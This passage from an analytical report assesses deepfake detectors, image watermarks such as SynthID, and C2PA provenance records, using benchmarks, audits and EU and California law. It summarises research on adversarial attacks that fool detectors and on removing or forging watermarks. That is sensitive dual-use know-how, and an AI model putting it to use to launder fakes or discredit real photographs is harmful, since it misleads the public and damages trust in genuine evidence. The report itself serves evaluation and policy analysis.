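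Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly from X, taken from a database of political deepfake incidents between 2018 and September 2025. Ten hired annotators labelled the items, and researchers who knew US politics checked the doubtful ones against fact-checking sites. The best academic detector had an AUC of 0.748 on images, and the best on video had 0.737.

Three detectors from DARPA's SemaFor programme did far worse on images. At their default settings they classified between 9% and 23% of the images correctly, because they labelled more than four-fifths of the fakes as genuine. Their developers had trained them on a narrow set of older generators, and the programme that paid for them has ended. These three are a small part of what SemaFor produced, but they suggest that a detector needs continued funding to stay useful, and so costs more than the original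 research grant.

Commercial tools did better. Reality Defender classified 93.5% of the images correctly, with an AUC of 0.958, and missed 5.5% of the fakes. This is good evidence that a commercial product can work on images that have circulated.

However, the sample makes all the tools look more accurate because most of the images were fake. The paper's text gives 214 fake and 18 genuine images, but its accuracy tables fit only a split of about 200 fake and 32 genuine. A program that called every image fake would be 86% accurate on that split, and only four of the nine tools did better. The published rates also imply that Reality Defender labeled about four of the 32 genuine images as fake.

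All three commercial video tools were less accurate than always answering "fake", which would have been right 81.5% of the time. Incode scored 77.3%, AI or Not 75.1% and Hive Moderation 44.5%. Hive had the highest AUC of the three, at 0.78, but at its default setting it labelled two-thirds of the fake videos genuine.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on a small set of 100 images chosen for difficulty, 79 fake and 21 genuine. The models were five commercial products, 24 open-source detectors and seven general-purpose chatbots. The fakes included nearly identical face swaps, stills from video generators, and genuine photographs in which a phone's AI had altered one small area. Of the 100 images, 78 were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The table shows the commercial products, two of the open-source detectors and, for comparison, a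 program that always answers "fake".

| Detector | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96% | 99% | 3 of 21 | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | 85% | 84% | 2 of 21 | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | 49% | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.923 |
| Hive | 45% | 30% | 0 of 21 | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | 41% | 25% | 0 of 21 | 0.702 |
| DRCT (open) | 47% | 35% | 2 of 21 | 0.866 |
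| dima806 (open) | 81% | 100% | 19 of 21 | 0.655 |
| Always "fake" | 79% | 100% | 21 of 21 | 0.5 |

dima806 called 98 of the 100 images fake, so its much higher accuracy does not show that it is a better detector than TruthScan. TruthScan and Hive rank fakes above genuine images well, but their default thresholds are so high that they miss roughly two-thirds of the fakes. A customer could lower the threshold, but choosing a better one requires files already known to be genuine or fake, which most users do not have.

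The benchmark's main weakness is its small number of genuine images. Three false alarms in 21 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false positive rate between 3% and 36%. Even zero false alarms in 21 would be compatible with a rate as high as 16%. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each model once and describe the benchmark as a stress test that does not estimate accuracy in everyday use.

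The evidence on audio has a larger gap. Of these four evaluations, only *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested detectors on cloned voices. VendorBench-100 contains only still images, Lin and colleagues excluded genuine footage with fake audio, and the DeepFake-MIX tests cover faces.

### How much compression still matters

Some detectors from 2026 perform almost as well on compressed files, because their developers trained them on degraded copies. When Wu and colleagues applied increasingly heavy JPEG compression to 1,000 videos, the AUC of LOGER, one of these detectors, fell by only 1.1 points out of 100. GenD, a strong earlier detector, fell from 91.9 to 86.9 in the same test. Strong blurring lowered LOGER's AUC by 4.7 points and that of Effort, another earlier detector, by 11.7.

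The software in *LITE* (Di Chiara, Teglia and Amerini, 2026) first estimates whether a picture is an original, a copy that has passed through social media or a photograph of a screen, then passes it to a model trained for that condition. It correctly identified pictures as real or fake for 98.2% of originals, 97.6% of those shared on social media and 94.2% of those recaptured from a screen. The test set had equal numbers of genuine and fake images, so a surplus of fakes did not inflate these scores.

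Compression looks like a problem that better training can largely solve, but unfamiliar genuine pictures are harder. Di Chiara and colleagues also tested LITE, without retraining, on pictures from another collection that had passed through Facebook, Telegram and X. It caught at least 95% of the fakes from every generator, but it also wrongly flagged 88% to 92% of the genuine portraits from one source, a set of aligned and carefully cropped faces, probably because their polished look resembles the output of a modern generator. On genuine photographs from a second source, it wrongly flagged 15% to 18%, which is still a high rate of false alarms.

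Reality Defender's results also varied by test. Its AUC was 0.958 on political images and 0.890 on VendorBench-100. Wu and colleagues measured 0.70 on the validation images of a 2026 contest for detecting badly degraded deepfakes. LOGER scored 0.92 on the same images, and 0.88 to 0.89 on the contest's final tests, which included kinds of damage absent from its training data. An organisation has to test a detector on its own files to know how well it will perform on them.

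### When most uploads are genuine

Fakes are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in these collections, so a larger share of the ordinary uploads a detector flags are genuine. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine files. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine files, so only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged files are fake.

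If only the false positive rate changes, falling to 0.1%, the detector flags 990 genuine files along with the 9,000 fakes, so 90% of the files it flags are fake. The last two rows of the table apply the rates that Miyachi and Uys measured on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* to the same million uploads, assuming first that all are images and then that all are videos.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine files flagged | All files flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
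|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 90% |
| BitMind, images: catches 58%, wrongly flags 1% | 5,800 | 9,900 | 15,700 | 37% |
| BitMind, videos: catches 24%, wrongly flags 1% | 2,400 | 9,900 | 12,300 | 20% |

Automatic removal would be indefensible in the first case, because the platform would delete more than five genuine posts for every fake. In the second case, it would delete about one genuine post for every nine fakes. That might be tolerable for material that does severe harm, if the platform restores wrongly deleted posts quickly. It would be much harder to justify for news footage, where the deleted post might be the only recording of an event.

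A much worse detector can still be useful if people review the files it flags. At a 5% false positive rate, about one in every six or seven flagged files is fake, compared with one in 100 among all uploads. If each file takes two minutes, reviewing the flagged files takes 1,950 hours, while checking every upload would take more than 33,000. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the review takes 333 hours. At either rate, the detector misses 1,000 fakes, so reviewers never see them. Reviewers also need evidence besides the detector's score, such as the uploader's history or an earlier copy of the picture, or they will confirm its mistakes.

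The same detector is far more useful to a fact-checker who receives only suspicious files. If half of those files are fake, about 95% of the detector's alarms are correct, even with a 5% false positive rate.

None of these four evaluations gives a platform good reason to assume a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to run about 3,000 genuine files, similar to those the platform's users upload, through the detector without a false alarm.

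## How easily can detectors and watermarks be defeated?

Compressing a picture accidentally damages the evidence that a detector needs, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage while leaving the picture looking the same. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) express this difference mathematically in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark. A detector can handle ordinary edits if it works on average across the edits people usually make, but to be secure it must work under the worst edit anyone can find. Training on damaged copies helps a lot with ordinary edits, but they write that training against the worst case "remains largely unsolved".

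How easily a detector can be defeated also depends on what the attacker knows about it. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate how each pixel affects the result. Otherwise, they can practise on a different detector and hope the attack also works on the target, or submit many versions of a file to a public checker and learn from the results. Some attacks on watermarks don't require access to any detector.

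### Attacks on trained detectors

Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, attacked six published image detectors using little computing power. They changed no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range, which people do not notice. On a test set of 1,000 genuine and 1,000 synthetic images, four detectors misclassified every image after the attack, a fifth got two right and the sixth got 35 right.

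This fall in accuracy is less dramatic than it looks, because five of the six detectors hardly worked beforehand. Two of them had caught one fake in 1,000. Only D3 had been much use, classifying 84% of the images correctly, and its accuracy fell below 2%.

The results on genuine images are more worrying, because someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could circulate a copy that detectors flag as fake. Before the attack, the six detectors recognised between 65% and 99.5% of genuine images. Afterwards, none recognised more than 1.1%. An untouched copy, if one exists, would still pass.

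Hashmi and colleagues propose a system that never labels a picture fake. It tests how closely an image generator can reproduce a picture, and certifies as authentic only those pictures that the generator reproduces badly. They set the threshold so that about 1% of synthetic pictures pass, with a separate threshold that allows for attackers. The system resisted attack better than the six detectors did, but it leaves many genuine photographs undecided, and will probably leave more undecided as generators improve.

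Attackers seldom have a copy of the detector they want to beat. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) measured how much this protects detectors. They trained five detector designs on one collection of face forgeries and ran three attacks on each. The attacker prepared the changes to the pictures on a detector of either the same design as the target or a different one. The pictures came from either the training collection or an unfamiliar one.

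They also tried the usual defence, adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled attacked images to the training data. In this study, such images made up a fifth of the data. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over all five designs and all three attacks.

| Training | Familiar images, same design | Familiar images, different design | Unfamiliar images, same design | Unfamiliar images, different design |
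|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| Simplest attack only | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, prepared on several designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Keeping the design secret gives only limited protection. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had practised on the same design, and 89.8% of the time when they had practised on a different one.

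Adversarial training works very well on familiar images. On unfamiliar ones, all three training recipes in the table left the detectors worse off than no adversarial training. A few other recipes helped slightly, but the best of them only lowered the error rate to 48% or 49%, about what guessing would give. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the quirks of particular attacks. When they trained on two attacks and tested on the third, the third attack succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, even on familiar images and the same design.

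The figures for unfamiliar images need some care because they include images the detectors would have misclassified anyway. On untouched images from that collection, the detectors' average AUC was only 0.80. Adversarial training raised it slightly.

All five designs are research models published between 2017 and 2023, and commercial detectors may hold up better. Serrano and colleagues also leave compression for later work. A platform that re-encodes an attacked picture may well remove some of the attacker's changes, so attacks could succeed less often on files that have passed through social media.

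Audio detectors have a different weakness, which comes from watermarks. Many voice generators now watermark their output, so a detector trained on that output can learn to recognise the watermark instead of traces of synthesis. It may then flag a genuine recording as fake if someone has added a watermark to it. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) calls this a "mark-to-frame" failure. To isolate it, the researchers compared recordings with copies that were identical except for the addition of one of four known watermarks, or all four at once. They tested their own detector and then a commercial one that they could access only through its public interface. If the failure is common, wider use of watermarks could make trained detectors less reliable.

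### How a watermark detector decides

Many watermarks hide a short string of ones and zeros. The detector reads the string back and counts how many bits match the original. It returns a one or a zero for every position, even when a file has no watermark. If those readings behaved like fair coin flips, an unmarked file would match all 20 bits of a given 20-bit string once in 1,048,576 files on average.

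Cropping or compression can flip some of the bits in a marked file, and a detector that insists on a perfect match will then miss it. Suppose it accepts up to two errors. There is one way to make no errors, 20 ways to make one and 190 ways to make two, so the chance that an unmarked file passes is

(1 + 20 + 190) / 1,048,576 = 211 / 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000.

The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of this tolerance. The second column assumes that damage flips each bit of a marked file with a probability of 5%.

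| Errors allowed | Damaged marked files recognised | Chance that an unmarked file passes | False alarms per 100 million unmarked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 95 |
| 2 | 92% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 20,000 |
| 5 | 99.97% | About 1 in 48 | About 2.1 million |

A longer message eases the trade-off because it allows more errors before chance matches become common. But more bits are harder to hide without visibly changing the picture.

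Gowal and colleagues point out that real readings are not fair coin flips, so designers cannot rely on this arithmetic alone. SynthID has a separate score for whether a mark is present, and its developers set the threshold by experiment. They run the detector on n images known to be unmarked and count the k images that score at least as high as the file being tested. If (1 + k) / (n + 1) is no more than 0.001, they can call the file marked and expect a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. This takes at least 999 unmarked images, which have to resemble those the detector will be used on. The system can also return no answer.

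With the threshold at that rate, Google's researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, such as rotation, added noise and photo filters. The detector found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength. After the harshest edits it found 99.7%, compared with 83% for the best rival scheme. Google chose the edits and produced the figures itself, but the margin over the rivals is large.

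Outside the laboratory, copying or editing an image has sometimes defeated detection, but not always. The watermark in a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital survived screenshots and resharing, according to The Next Web. However, the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that Google's tool missed a Google image after someone had photographed it on a screen. It also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's new detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after they had been cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

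### Removing the mark

Visible marks are the easiest to remove. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and put a small logo on the videos. Within a week, tutorials for removing it had appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that removed the logo and tested three, all of which worked within seconds.

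Some users did not need to remove a visible watermark, because videos from the higher-quality Sora 2 Pro had none. One unmarked copy of a fake clip, in which a woman on a train proposes to a stranger, drew almost 5 million likes on TikTok. OpenAI also attached signed records to the videos and kept internal search tools that could trace them, but TikTok viewers see neither.

Invisible marks take more skill to remove, though perhaps not much more money. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed them without the key, access to the detector or knowledge of which scheme had made the mark. Across nine schemes, detectors read an average of only 53% of the hidden bits correctly after the attack, when guessing gives 50%. Against SynthID, the attack succeeded every time in their tests without reducing the images' visual quality. A fast version takes half a second per image and about six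 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

This result is a serious problem for Google's strategy. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, and say they wanted to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run on a large scale, but this attack takes only half a second of computing. Google also limits how often anyone may query the detector, which does nothing against an attack that never queries it. Cao and colleagues also built a detector for images that their own tool had treated, with promising results. But a platform that used it would again be relying on a trained detector, which attackers could also try to defeat.

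*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested 48 pairings of watermarks on two image collections and found that adding a second watermark can erase the first. Whoever marks a picture last can then plausibly claim to have made it. The first watermark might also be erased without any attacker, if someone edits one company's picture with another company's software.

### Forging the mark

Attackers can also forge watermarks, which harms different people than removing them does. If someone copies a watermark from a synthetic picture onto a genuine photograph, a checker will report that the photograph came from an AI tool. A politician could use this to deny an embarrassing picture.

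*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that can remove a watermark or copy it onto another picture using only one watermarked image. The paper warns that attackers could flood detection systems with false positives. If a publisher watermarks its authentic pictures, a forger could also make a fake look authentic by copying the mark onto it.

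*Reject and Report* (2026) tested an existing watermarking scheme against forgeries in which the attacker makes a new picture that carries the mark of an old one. The scheme accepted up to 46% of them. It treated the rest as ordinary unmarked images, so the company whose mark was being forged would not know about the attack and could not change its keys or warn platforms. The paper proposes a watermark whose detector identifies forgeries as forgeries. One of its examples is a mark copied onto a real photograph from the US military's public image library.

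Gowal and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which a company could accept a mark only if the picture also matches a fingerprint the company stored when its generator made the original. Storage costs and false matches grow with the number of fingerprints, so the company would have to delete old ones.

Forgery weakens the best feature of watermarks, which is that a positive result is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated. It matters most when someone has a motive to pass off a genuine picture as fake, as in a trial or a war, and much less for a viral joke.

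### Tests by outsiders

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, reports the first independent test of OpenAI's use of SynthID. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-Image-2 on April 21, 2026, Ali collected 200 pictures that people had posted on X and attributed to the model. For comparison, Ali used 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of the AI pictures and none of the photographs.

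The total is low mostly because of when the pictures were posted. The checker found no mark in the 145 pictures posted before April 25, so OpenAI probably began adding it around then, almost a month before announcing it. Among the 55 pictures posted from that day on, the checker found the mark in 36, or 65%. Some of the other 19 may have lost their marks on X. But people may also have posted pictures made earlier in the week, and Ali could not confirm that every picture came from OpenAI. The checker raised no false alarms in 200 photographs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.8%.

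The SynthID watermark added little in this sample, because at least one other tool caught every AI picture that it caught. Hive, a commercial trained detector, caught 168 of the 200 AI pictures with no false alarms. Ali also tried flagging a picture only when at least two of the five tools agreed, which caught 183 AI pictures and wrongly flagged four photographs. An attacker would presumably find it harder to beat several tools than one, but Ali did not test that, and in Serrano and colleagues' study, attacks that worked on one design often worked on others.

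Photographs from before 2014 cannot show how the checker treats a picture from a modern phone. Two other problems arose without an attacker. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's SynthID Detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Earlier, the chatbot Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file in a conversation when users uploaded another. Schenk reported the pattern, and Google fixed it in July.

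Google opened the SynthID Detector to everyone two weeks before Full Fact's report. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that the terms bar bulk queries. A company might want that limit because an attacker who can query a detector often enough can learn to evade it, even if its workings are secret (*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026). The limit also makes the tool less useful to a researcher with thousands of files to check.

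In August 2026, laws in California and the European Union were beginning to require AI companies to offer detection tools. That month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognised every test image that its own generator had made.

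That is a poor result, because recognising its own company's mark is a watermark detector's easiest task. For now, many fakes will pass a check even when nobody has tried to evade detection.

### Marks that people leave in place

Defenders of watermarks reply that most people who make fakes are not skilled attackers. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told 404 Media that watermarks would still work against less persistent users but would not stop "dedicated bad actors". She called watermarks "the bare minimum", and neither she nor the forensics specialist Hany Farid thought that tools that remove Sora's watermarks were a reason to give up on watermarking.

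Several cases support this reply. SynthID exposed the McConnell picture and, according to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), a fake photograph of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that SynthID also identified a picture that people wrongly said showed a London march on May 16, 2026. That picture had been online since at least February, so its date alone would have disproved the claim.

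In most of these cases, people found the mark late. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the McConnell picture had already spread widely when Snopes checked it. An earlier check could sometimes have prevented the harm. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) reports that five British news organisations published pictures of earthquake damage that were very likely AI-made. Google Lens, an image search tool, flagged them as "made with Google AI". The outlets took the pictures down after Full Fact got in touch, but an editor could have run the same check before publication.

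A mark that is easy to remove can still be worth having, because checking for it takes the viewer little effort and sometimes shows that the media is synthetic. Finding no mark is no reassurance that the media is real, since the people with the most to gain from a fake are also the most likely to remove its mark.

The harm that watermarks could prevent depends on how many harmful fakes carry one. The share of harmful fakes that a check can catch is the product of three numbers: the share made with generators that add a watermark, the share of those whose makers don't tamper with it, and the share of the remaining watermarks that the detector can read. If these were 50%, 90% and 95%, for example, a check would catch 43% of harmful fakes. Researchers have carefully measured only the third number.

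The available counts do not show how often harmful fakes carry a detectable watermark. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that more than 100 billion items carried the SynthID watermark by May 2026, but that figure covers everything the generators made, most of it presumably harmless. Fact-checkers' cases are also a biased sample, because an article can credit SynthID only when the item had a detectable mark.

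Plenty of synthetic media also carries no watermark. *The Watermark Shortcut* made its synthetic speech with six open voice generators and simply switched off their built-in watermarks. Pictures that OpenAI's tools made before the company adopted SynthID have no such watermark either, and Farid expects that someone will always release a generator without safeguards.

A better estimate would come from testing a random sample of harmful fakes, which investigators had identified by other means, for every known watermark. No published study appears to have done this. The result would still be a minimum, because a file whose watermark someone has removed tests the same as one that never had a watermark.

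## Does provenance information reach the people who need it?

For the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight social platforms. Seven gave viewers no sign that the video was synthetic. YouTube did, but only in a description that viewers had to open, and the wording did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials from the file, so even a viewer who knew how to check them would have found nothing.

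Nobody had attacked this file, and its generator had marked it properly. The information was lost on the way to the viewer.

### How Content Credentials work

When someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture, OpenAI's software makes it and then writes a set of statements about it, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. These can cover when and with what tool the file was made, how it was edited, and whether AI was involved. The software also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it covers. It puts the hash and the other assertions into a manifest, signs the manifest with OpenAI's private key and embeds it in the picture file. A certificate, like those websites use to prove their identity, links the key to OpenAI.

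A program called a validator checks the record. It recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, tests the signature with OpenAI's public key, and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted issuers. If every check passes, it displays the assertions. A viewer can run the validator on a website, or a platform can run it during upload and use the result to apply an AI label.

The hash stops matching as soon as a platform compresses the picture, and a screenshot contains no manifest. For these cases the standard allows what Erokhin and Komendantova call a soft binding, which is a fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark. A validator can use the watermark to find a copy of the manifest and show the viewer the full history, provided that someone has kept a copy in a database, the watermark has survived, and the validator knows which database to search.

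A watermark can also help without a database. OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the record holds more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. The company extended SynthID to audio in July. OpenAI's public checker gives no verdict when it finds neither signal, because someone may have stripped both.

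### What a valid record proves

A valid provenance record shows only that someone with access to the signing key vouched for its assertions, and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file. It doesn't prove that what the picture shows is real, since a camera would correctly sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

Even this limited guarantee can fail. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the security of recent versions of the standard and the tools that implement it. In one of their cases, the photographer Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to put a valid signature on an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.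 C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy.

To protect privacy, Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left location data outside the part of the file that the hash covers, so that owners could delete it later. The researchers changed the location on a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. They could also replace the timestamp on a record undetected. Some records expire. A picture from a pilot project at Arizona's election office validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

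Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This is sound advice for anyone who must prove that a photograph is genuine. C2PA's flaws matter less for labelling AI pictures in a feed, since few people would forge a record that marks their own picture as synthetic, though someone might forge one to discredit another person's real photograph.

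Most files still have no provenance record. The press standards body IPTC checks pictures for provenance records called C2PA manifests as it collects them, and IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports 15 manifests among 6,845 images, or 0.22%. If 0.22% of genuine photographs had a record and no fakes did, finding no record should raise a person's estimate that a picture is fake from 50% to about 50.1%.

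Cameras that sign their photographs could eventually change this, but adoption has been slow. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon added signing to the Z6 III in August 2025, then suspended it because of the signing flaw, and had not restored it by early 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 Pro also signs photographs, and it matters more because it is a phone. Apple has been involved in similar efforts, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). Even if every new phone signed its pictures, people would keep using older phones for years.

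### From the generator to the feed

The ChatGPT picture has to pass six points before a stranger can learn from its provenance record. The examples in the table come from the Washington Post's test, IPTC's analysis of an audit in March 2026, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026.

| Point on the route | How the record gets lost or ignored | Example |
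|---|---|---|
| Generation | The tool writes no record, or uses another format | Meta AI wrote IPTC's plain metadata and no C2PA manifest |
| Saving and editing | A screenshot, resizing or a format change removes it | OpenAI warns of all three |
| Upload | The platform looks for a different format or version | Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's |
| Processing | The platform strips the record | All eight platforms did this to the Sora video |
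| Display | The platform shows no label, or puts it in the description | 40% of the AI labels on Instagram were not directly visible |
| Resharing | The downloaded copy carries no record | Only TikTok consistently attached one to labelled files |

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this route with almost exactly this picture. On September 21, 2026, they asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The researchers posted them from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later.

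Instagram and X labelled the ChatGPT picture. TikTok did not, although it lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original provenance records were missing, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers still recognised their own companies' files. SynthID therefore worked as OpenAI had hoped, but only for people who knew to use a checker.

### What the audits found

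Indicator ran the first large audit in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

The repeat test in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved. The table shows those results beside those of the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

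| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the September test included seven more AI tools and far fewer files. The comparison is fairer for files from Google, Meta and OpenAI alone. Instagram labelled all five of those in September, compared with 14% in March. TikTok labelled three of the five. Five files is a tiny sample, but a platform that still labelled only 14% of such files would almost never label all five.

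The September results also varied by generator. Platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini, four of seven from OpenAI, four of seven from Adobe and one of seven from Kling AI, a Chinese video generator. X labelled neither of Adobe's two files, although both carried valid records and Adobe co-founded the coalition behind C2PA. Fifteen of the 17 files carried some machine-readable signal when they were generated. Platforms left 18 of the 52 uploads of these files unlabelled.

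These tests favour the platforms because nobody tried to remove a signal. To see what reaches viewers in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Among posts they found with search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes in the EU's sense, which covers realistic fakes of events and places as well as people. Platforms had labelled 14 of them (33%), though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 48%. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, which platforms may also miss.

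Among deepfakes in the 500-post sample that showed a view count, the median was 160,000 views. Labels were more common on posts whose captions contained words such as "deepfake" or "aigenerated", presumably because people who announce their use of AI also tend to leave the provenance signals in place.

The situation looks even worse in advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports Resemble AI's count of ad files that 509 brands ran on Facebook and Instagram. The count depends on the accuracy of the company's own detector, which flagged one file in 11, implying a total of about 37,000. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine files, about half of the 3,379 flags would be mistakes, but two disclosures among the remaining 1,700 or so would still be a disclosure rate close to zero.

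### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and professional users to visibly disclose deepfakes. Both duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

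The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced on June 10. The Code generally asks providers for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprints and logs can supplement these but are not enough by themselves, according to the law firm PLMJ. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, and by February 2, 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service, according to the law firm Freshfields. The aim is to spare people from running each company's checker in turn. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply. Others have to justify their own measures to regulators, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026).

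California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Most of this table comes from a comparison of the two in *AI View* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons.

| Subject | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark output | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users |
| Detection | The Code requires a tool for the provider's own marks | Free public tool for the provider's own output |
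| Visible labels | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | Providers must offer users the option |
| Platforms | Article 50 doesn't require them to keep or show marks | No knowing removal of records, from January 1, 2027 |
| Cameras and phones | No duty under Article 50 | Option to embed a record, on by default, in devices first produced for sale from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

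California requires both provenance and detection, and the EU's Code commits its signatories to both. However, the detection they call for means reading a company's own marks, and neither obliges anyone to build a detector that infers from traces in the media that it is synthetic. A company that pays for a watermark reader is therefore carrying out its marking duty, so these laws treat provenance and detection as parts of the same requirement. Indicator and WITNESS found problems with compliance when they looked for the companies' detection tools in August 2026.

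The EU's rules can leave viewers unaware that content is AI-generated. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can meet its marking duty while a person who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The duty to disclose deepfakes visibly would not help that person much either, because it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who post many of the fakes on social media.

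Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them. California's rules go further. From January they forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance records, where technically feasible, and the Washington Post reports that platforms will also have to make provenance information conspicuously available to users. If platforms complied, both failures in the newspaper's test would be fixed.

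### Money, technology or will

Lack of money is the least convincing explanation for these failures, because the platforms belong to some of the richest companies in the world and reading a metadata field costs far less than running a neural network on every upload.

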